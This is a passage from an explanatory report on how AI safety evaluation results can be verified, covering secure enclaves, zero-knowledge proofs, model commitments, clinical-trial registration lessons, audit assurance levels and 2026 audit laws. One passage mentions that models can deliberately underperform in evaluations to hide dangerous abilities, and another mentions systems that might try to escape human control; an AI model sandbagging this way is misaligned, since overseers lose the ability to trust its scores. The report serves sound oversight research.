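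The two evaluators were AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used requests from MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks. These requests covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The institute used its own private requests for harmful content relevant to Singapore.

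The software came from OpenMined, another non-profit. In 2024 it had organised a trial between Anthropic and the UK institute, but that trial used an old public model and five public questions, so neither side risked anything. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind saw neither the requests nor the model's responses in the 2026 pilot.

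The enclave ran on a Google cloud machine with one NVIDIA H100 graphics chip and a processor that used TDX, Intel's enclave technology. Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA figure that this requires less than 5% extra computing, far below the overhead in the Cambridge trial. They found that legal agreements and code review were now the main obstacle.

Each side could also hide parts of its code from the other if the hidden parts used only functions from an approved list that can't send data out of the enclave. The two sides approved each other's code before it ran and could agree who would receive the result. In AVERI's test, AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its staff graded them. The hardware could therefore authenticate the answers at most, and a reader would have to trust AVERI for the grades.

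The technical report shows that two organisations managed to run a test without exchanging their secrets, but it gives no scores for the model.

The report describes several weaknesses. Google found it too difficult to rebuild the model from open-source components alone, so outsiders couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. Google told AVERI, which accepted this. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't reproduce the builds because each requires a private signing key. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

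Google therefore supplied the model, the cloud and the verification. Normally the cloud provider and the developer are separate companies, which gives an evaluator some reassurance, but here Google was both. Intel and NVIDIA were the only independent companies in the chain, and because Google checked the attestation itself, it might have been able to produce a false verdict without their help. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation.

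This matters little for a pilot without published scores, since Google would have gained almost nothing by cheating, but it would matter much more for a result that could delay a release. In that case, Google could run the model in an enclave on another company's cloud, and the evaluator could check the chip makers' signatures without using Google's services.

### Flaws in the hardware

Reviewers have found serious flaws in TDX more than once. Google Project Zero (2023), a team of security researchers, reported ten confirmed vulnerabilities in code for the first version. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a second review by Google and Intel, this time of version 1.5. The review found five vulnerabilities, according to CRN's *Intel: Google Helped Us Find Vulnerabilities In Xeon's TDX Security Feature*, and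 the worst would have let an untrusted operator defeat TDX completely. Intel said in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* that it had patched all five. Microsoft also reviewed version 1.5 with Intel, and their report lists at least six vulnerabilities.

On 11 August 2026, sixteen days before Google DeepMind announced the pilot, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* disclosed more flaws, which affected all of its confidential machines that relied on TDX. Someone who controlled the host computer could have used them to get around attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. Google had installed the fixes before the disclosure. The technical report doesn't give the dates of the pilot's tests, so readers can't tell whether they ran before the fixes. Nothing suggests that anyone exploited the flaws, but the cloud provider was the company best placed to do so.

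Some attacks work without such a flaw. In April 2026, researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google claimed that a malicious cloud host could infer private data by watching how a program uses shared parts of the processor. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel answered that developers can prevent this by writing the enclave's software carefully. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting on AI verification, notes that enclaves also give limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip. Switching from Intel to AMD would not avoid these problems, since Google Cloud's bulletins list flaws in AMD's enclaves too.

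In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, the security firm CENSUS examined the same combination of Google's cloud, TDX and H100 chips, and confirmed that the basic attestation and isolation worked as intended. It also criticised the lack of source code for some firmware and the reliance on services run by the vendors, much as Trask and colleagues do.

Because of such discoveries, an attestation can lose value long after the chip signs it. If a researcher reveals in August that attackers could forge attestations, a reader can no longer be sure of a result from May. Each attestation includes the version of the chip's low-level code, so the reader can reject attestations from versions with known flaws, but is then left with no attested result. The discovery would not affect a hash commitment made in May. If the evaluator still has the requests and the developer still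 has the model, they can rerun the test on repaired hardware.

### Proving a score with mathematics

With a zero-knowledge proof, readers don't have to trust a chip maker or a cloud provider. The developer commits to the model, runs the test on its own computers, and produces a short proof file. Anyone with the commitment, the questions and the claimed score can check it. If the score is false, the developer can't feasibly produce a proof that passes, and a valid proof reveals nothing about the model beyond the score.

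To make a proof, the developer turns the model's calculation into equations between whole numbers and commits to the intermediate results. The checker doesn't repeat the calculation, but tests the equations at random points. Suppose the correct result of one step is the list 3, 1, 4, and the developer claims 3, 1, 5. The checker picks a random number z and treats each list as a formula:

3 + z + 4z² and 3 + z + 5z²

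These differ by z², so they agree only if z is 0. In general, two different lists of n numbers agree for at most n − 1 values of z. With a million numbers in each list and 2^128 possible values of z, a false list has a chance of about 3 in 10^33 of passing. The developer must commit to the list before anyone picks z, because a developer who knew z could invent a false list that agrees at that point.

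Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large grids of numbers. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses a similar check for these multiplications. For two 1,000-by-1,000 grids, the check reduces the number of conditions to prove from roughly a billion to roughly two million.

Generating a proof takes far longer than running the calculation it covers. In 2024, South and colleagues proposed using such proofs to verify evaluations of machine-learning models. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues described that approach as orders of magnitude slower than their own.

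Researchers have since worked with larger models. *ZKTorch* (2025) covers a standard industry set of models for small devices, as well as Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on a single server. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports how long an older system, zkLLM, takes for a complete run of the same Llama model. The most recent paper, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), covers models of up to 13 billion parameters.

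| Source of the timing | Parameters | What it covers | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 7 billion | One complete run | 388 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | The main operations, measured separately and added up | 131 seconds |
| Wang | 671 billion | Looking up the input words | 4,823 seconds |
| Wang | 671 billion | One step that encodes word positions | 19,275 seconds |

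Wang's model, a version of DeepSeek-V3, is by far the largest, but the paper times only individual components on one workstation. The position step alone took more than five hours, and the model repeats it in every layer. The 131-second figure is also not the time for a finished proof. The largest model here with a measured proof of a complete run therefore has 7 billion parameters. Checking a proof takes only 2.4 seconds with zkLLM and under half a second with Liang and colleagues' method.

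If each of 1,000 requests in test 6 needed one 388-second proof, the developer would need four and a half days to produce them all. That might be acceptable for an important test of a small model. According to the workshop summary, recent progress makes real-time proofs for leading models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a much faster method. The company commits to all the intermediate values, which takes a few milliseconds, and the customer checks the calculation along only one path through the model. But this leaves the rest of the calculation unchecked and reveals the model's parameters on that path to the customer.

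Test 6 would also fit poorly into the scheme of Liang and colleagues. Their proof covers a number computed directly from the model, such as the probability it assigns to a given text. They suggest measuring safety by the probability the model assigns to a refusal. The evaluator in test 6 instead reads the model's answers and decides which count as refusals. To prove that score, the developer would have to include an automatic grader in the proof, and readers would have to trust the grader's classifications.

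The requests are also a public part of the statement being proved, so the developer and anyone who checks the proof can see all of them. An enclave can keep the requests secret, which is a strong reason to prefer one when the questions are dangerous or the evaluator wants to reuse them.

### Committing to the model before choosing the questions

Luck and colleagues obtained a valid certificate of over 99% accuracy for a model that scored under 30% on fresh data. To prevent this, they propose requiring a fixed order of events.

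1. The developer commits to the model.
2. The evaluator draws test questions at random from a chosen source, independently of the model and its training data.
3. The developer proves how the committed model performs on those questions.

Liang and colleagues use the same order. The developer can't adapt the model to the questions, because any change would break the commitment.

Luck and colleagues also calculate how many questions the evaluator needs. Suppose the evaluator wants the model to answer no more than 10% of dangerous requests, and adds a margin δ (delta) for chance. For n fresh requests, the probability that the score is misleading by more than the margin is at most

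2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 requests and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is about 0.0007. The model passes if it answers at most 12% of the requests, and a model whose true rate is above 14% has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. With only 1,000 requests, the same confidence requires a margin of about 6 points, so a pass would show only that the true rate is probably below 22%.

More questions also require more proofs. At 131 seconds each, proofs for 10,000 requests would take the developer about 15 days. The developer will then have seen every question, so the evaluator will need a new set for the next model. Luck and colleagues mention other options, such as continuous checks on customers' own queries, but leave the analysis of their drawbacks to future work. Their main experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, and they report only preliminary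 results for neural networks. The calculation above applies to any kind of model.

However, it applies only to requests from the source the evaluator chose. If the evaluator had drawn all its requests from an English-language collection, the model could have passed a test of 10,000 fresh requests, and nobody would have discovered the weakness that test 6 revealed. Schnabl and colleagues also cite evidence that models can deliberately underperform in evaluations. A model that hid a dangerous ability would get a low score, and an enclave or a proof would confirm that the score was computed correctly.

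### Is the tested model the one customers use?

A developer could still switch to a different model after passing the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that developers may have a commercial incentive to do this, because making a model useful can conflict with making it score well in a safety test. They suggest giving each version of a model an identifier that reveals nothing about the model. A commitment to the model's parameters could serve as this identifier.

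The technical report on Google's pilot doesn't mention a published hash of the parameters, so AVERI and readers have to take Google's word that the model in the enclave was the Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that customers use.

Attestable Audits addresses this with a further stage, in which the developer serves customers from an enclave. The enclave fetches the audit's attestation from the log, hashes the model it has loaded, and stops if the hash doesn't match the attestation. Each customer gets an answer with an attestation that links it to the tested model and its score. If the answer is harmful, the customer can show a regulator that it came from a model that had passed the audit.

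Luck and colleagues describe a version that needs no special hardware, in which the developer sends a zero-knowledge proof with every answer. At the speeds above, a customer might wait minutes for each proof. Enclaves are faster, but the workshop summary says current ones are generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose parameters take up several terabytes of memory. The H100 in Google's pilot had 80 gigabytes of memory. The summary still says that current methods can prove which model version is running, and reports that Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype.

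A system can behave differently from the one tested even if its parameters match, because the company may have added filters that block some requests, given the model standing instructions, or changed how it selects each word. If the evaluator ran test 6 with a filter in place and the company later removed the filter, the model's hash would stay the same but the refusal rate would fall. The attestation therefore has to cover the whole system that customers use, and each update needs a new test. Customers also have to check the attestations, because a company could serve the tested model to those who check and a different one to everyone else.

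### Why an incident report is different

An evaluation score is the output of a fixed program on fixed data, so secure hardware or a mathematical proof can confirm it. An incident report describes what people and machines did, why they did it and what harm followed. Neither method can confirm a claim such as "an employee ignored the warning", because no program can compute whether that happened.

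These methods can still support parts of a report, for example by protecting a log or proving that it contains a particular entry. An enclave could also run an agreed language model over a developer's private logs and release only its answer to an agreed question. Outsiders would then know which model had processed which logs, but not whether the logs were complete or the answer reflected them accurately. An enclave would have signed the false entries in the Hugging Face transcripts along with the true ones.

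## What can contracts, laws and independent checking do that cryptography cannot?

A contract or a law can require a developer to create a record and open it, and can penalize refusal, whereas a cryptographic commitment can only make a discrepancy easier to prove. Medicine's long use of dated public records of research plans suggests that proof changes little unless someone looks for discrepancies and can punish those responsible.

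### Registered plans and published papers in medicine

In many countries, researchers who test a treatment on people must first enter their plan in a public registry. The plan lists the *outcomes* they will measure, such as deaths within a year, and names one or two as primary, meaning the ones the trial is mainly meant to measure. The main American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, dates its entries and keeps the old versions, so it works much like a timestamped commitment, except that the plan is already public and nobody has to reveal it later.

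In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared plans with papers for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they used a detailed plan dated before the trial began or, if they couldn't find one, the registry entry. They then checked the paper for every planned outcome and for new outcomes that weren't declared as new. They counted declared changes as correct reporting, because there can be good reasons to change a plan.

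Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. The team didn't judge whether these changes affected any trial's conclusions, so the 58 trials weren't necessarily misleading.

The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials. All five journals were listed as endorsing the reporting standard that the papers had breached, but they published only 23 of the letters. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received.

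American law also requires the sponsors of certain trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked the 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them (41%) and late for another 964. The remaining 1,523 had no results in the registry.

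The FDA could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day of delay. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion by then, but they found no public record of any fine or other enforcement action. An FDA official told them the agency's goal was voluntary compliance.

These studies show that many researchers and sponsors ignored a public rule when anyone could see them breaking it but they faced almost no consequences. They don't show that registration is useless, since neither compares trials with and without it. They also come from overlapping teams at Oxford who favour stricter enforcement, though both teams published their data. In the COMPare project, checking each trial took between one and seven hours.

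A reader who finds that report 6 is still closed is in a similar position to Goldacre's team. The reader can prove that a report is missing and write to the custodian, but the custodian can ignore the letter.

### Remedies for what commitments miss

The table matches institutional remedies to ways of misleading readers that a commitment can't prevent.

| Way of misleading readers | Remedy |
|---|---|
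| Never committing to a bad result, or running a test ten times and showing one pass | A legal duty to register every test before it starts |
| Delaying publication, or publishing a misleading summary | A right for evaluators to publish by a fixed date without approval |
| Withholding an embarrassing passage as if it were dangerous | Disclosure of every redaction and the reason for it |
| Softening a report before committing to it, or colluding on a false one | Funding that the developer doesn't control |
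| Refusing to open a report, or claiming to have lost it | A penalty that costs more than the worst result would |
| Losing the only copy, or showing different readers different collections | Several competing custodians |

A law requiring developers to register every test has to define what counts as a test, since engineers may run many informal checks. For medical studies, American law sets a narrow requirement. ClinicalTrials.gov had information on more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, but the law required registration and results for only a minority of them, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Early drug trials, for example, are exempt. An AI law could cover every run whose result a developer uses in a release decision or shows to outsiders. The developer could still run unregistered tests privately, but it would break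 the law if it based a release on one.

*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials and found that researchers had registered only 64% of them in advance, though the law may not have covered all the trials.

Publication rights help only if the evaluator has something worth publishing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. A contract can be more precise; for test 6, it could promise a fixed number of requests to the model, 20 working days, and the right to publish the score a month later, whatever it is.

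Developers can abuse a redaction rule by labelling everything a trade secret. An independent reviewer who can read the original can check each label without revealing the text. For example, the reviewer would accept "language withheld for security" in report 6 but reject "score withheld for security".

The evaluator's income matters most before there is anything to commit to. In *COMPare*, the registered plan was already public, but an evaluator who depends on the developer for the next contract can write a milder report from the start. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists other pressures, such as owning shares in an AI company or hoping to work at one, and cites research on financial auditing which found that such incentives bias auditors towards the management's view. If developers paid into a common fund and somebody else chose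 the evaluators, an evaluator would not lose the next contract for writing a harsh report.

A contract can also deal with a refusal to open reports without anyone going to court. A customer could agree to buy the model only if all eight reports are open by 1 March, and count any still closed as failed tests.

With several custodians, readers need only one to be honest. Suppose the evaluator gives copies of all eight reports to three custodians, each of which has a 10% chance of giving in to pressure to hide report 6. If they decide independently, the chance that all three hide it is 0.1%. But extra copies also raise the risk of a leak. If each custodian independently has a 5% chance of leaking the dangerous requests, the chance of at least one leak is about 14%, so it makes sense to give all three the scores and only one the requests. The developer shouldn't choose the custodians, because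 custodians would then compete to be lenient.

### How much an auditor can be sure of

These remedies mostly require an outsider who can see confidential material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of audits by outsiders with this access for the companies with the most capable models. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies.

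- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for all companies with leading models.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, depends less on the company's word and covers risks across the company. The paper sets this as a near-term goal for the companies furthest ahead.
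- **AAL-3** requires the auditor to take still less for granted.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to matter.

The paper considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now, for technical and organisational reasons. It calls for research and early pilots to develop the technology that both require. For example, it suggests having an AI system summarise or analyse material too sensitive to hand over.

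An auditor at AAL-1 who receives seven reports has to ask the company whether there were others. To rule out deception, the auditor would need evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word. Cryptographic tools could help provide it, for example through a log entry for every run or an attestation that links each score to a model. But better cryptography would remove only some of the obstacles to AAL-4, because the auditor would also need people who can interview staff, follow up a gap in the numbering, and notice that all the tests were in English.

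Brundage and colleagues devote much of their proposal to the auditors. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Audit findings would expire when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, for example after a major change to the model.

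Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies or promote audits of them, such as METR, Apollo Research and AVERI, so they have an interest in the proposal's success. But the strict independence rules would constrain those same organisations.

Under the proposal, the public might see only a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would see the full report. The argument for this is that much of the relevant detail is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret.

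### Evidence before verification

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the discussion of audits has started in the wrong place. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of a model's behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the model to do well on those tests.

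She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors find it hard to share details of their safety methods privately, so publication could help them learn which methods work. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, could help set standards. Readers could also tell good evaluators from lenient ones by examining how each reached its conclusions.

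Cotra accepts that readers will still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wants readers to be able to check the evaluators' scientific judgement. She concedes that full openness isn't possible. METR published its methods for the Hugging Face investigation, for example, but not the prompts it gave its AI agents. Anthropic's redactions also limited what METR could publish in October.

Her argument is strong for a claim such as "our models are under control", because a hash or an attestation can't make that claim precise. It is weaker for test 6, because "the model refuses at least 90% of these 1,000 requests" is already precise enough to verify, and publishing the requests would be dangerous. The disagreement with Brundage and colleagues is therefore partly about which claims matter most. If the greatest risks are ones nobody yet knows how to measure, readers won't learn much about them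 from a perfectly reliable record of today's test scores.

METR could still commit to its unpublished prompts, so that a later reviewer would know they were the original ones.

### What companies did about published findings

Publishing a finding also does not guarantee that a company will act on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, examined how companies responded to outside evaluations. The researchers collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, and extracted 1,120 separate findings. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a real safety hazard by developers' own published standards.

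Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a public response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The response had to be specific and proportionate, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179, or 86%.

Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly or without crediting the evaluator, so the share of findings they ignored could be much lower than 86%. But readers can't distinguish a quiet fix from no fix, and a customer who read report 6 would want to know whether the problem was fixed. The study also covers only published findings, so it doesn't show how companies respond to results that a contract keeps private.

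Governments responded only slightly more often. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved a binding measure. Like the medical studies, this suggests that finding a problem isn't the hardest part. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, as other industries have. For example, a law could require the developer to publish a reply to report 6 within 30 days and the evaluator to rerun the test after any fix.

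### What the 2026 measures require

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American law to require large developers of the most capable AI models to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has met the Act's requirements for its safety framework, the public document that explains how it handles catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage.

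According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer beyond the audit fee, which can't depend on the result. But the developer still hires the auditor and can look for a more agreeable one the following year.

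The technology supplier Carahsoft explains that a summary of the audit and a redacted report must be made public within 30 days and sent to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that developers must keep redacted information in its original form for five years. They must also publish machine-readable summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could still hide the 61.4 in an average, but the auditor could notice if it asked for the separate results.

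Carahsoft puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the earlier example of a hidden incident, only a cost above $500 million would deter the developer, and a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that. Most of the deterrent would have to come from lost customers and bad publicity, which again depend on people reading the reports.

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and both concern the auditors more than the records. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), such an organisation may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also create a procedure for suspending or removing organisations, which must take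 account of false statements in audit reports, poor documentation and conflicts of interest.

Each organisation must report annually on its methods and changes in its funding. It may redact trade secrets and security information, but it must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as security allows, and keep the original for five years. This is close to the redaction rule that readers of report 6 would need, but it covers the organisation's annual report about itself, not its findings about a model. SB 813 also doesn't require any developer to be audited.

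AB 1405, the other law, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as signed on the same day as SB 813. A public list of auditors helps a customer find out who wrote report 6, but finding out whether that report exists would take a registry of tests.

The White House accord of 29 September is weaker still, because it is voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed it. NPR reported that they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities, to check whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". None of the pledges in NPR's account covers what the auditor may publish or how long anyone must keep the evidence, so a company could honor them all without the auditor's report ever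 being published.

### When institutions fail

The case against relying on institutions is that they can be captured, pressured or closed. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. The firm ignored signs of fraud, and its staff shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in. If the firm had stored hashes of its working papers elsewhere, investigators could have seen which papers were missing, but not what they contained.

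Some critics think AI evaluators are already too close to the companies. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay from the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation organisations are not independent and that their work takes the burden of proof off the companies. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's arrangements with outside evaluators will produce meaningful oversight. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some evaluators have also been criticised for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. An administration that shared this criticism could exclude those evaluators, whatever the quality of their work.

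A developer can also pressure the employees whom evaluators need to talk to. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, and that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will hear less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

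In the study by DeVito and colleagues, the US government posted 31% of its trial results on time, the lowest share of any group.

Commitments are less exposed to these failures. Once many people have copied the hashes of the eight reports, no later director, minister or owner can change which text those hashes match. The medical studies also support this. Two journals rejected every letter from Goldacre's team, but they couldn't change the registry entries, and the team published its comparisons anyway. DeVito's team set up a public website that names the sponsors of overdue trials, without waiting for the FDA to act.

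However, both teams could read the plans. If the registry had contained only hashes, and the sponsors had refused to disclose the plans, the teams could have shown that plans existed but not that anyone had departed from them. An administration could also alter or shut down ClinicalTrials.gov, which is a government service, so researchers would need copies of its entries as well as their hashes.
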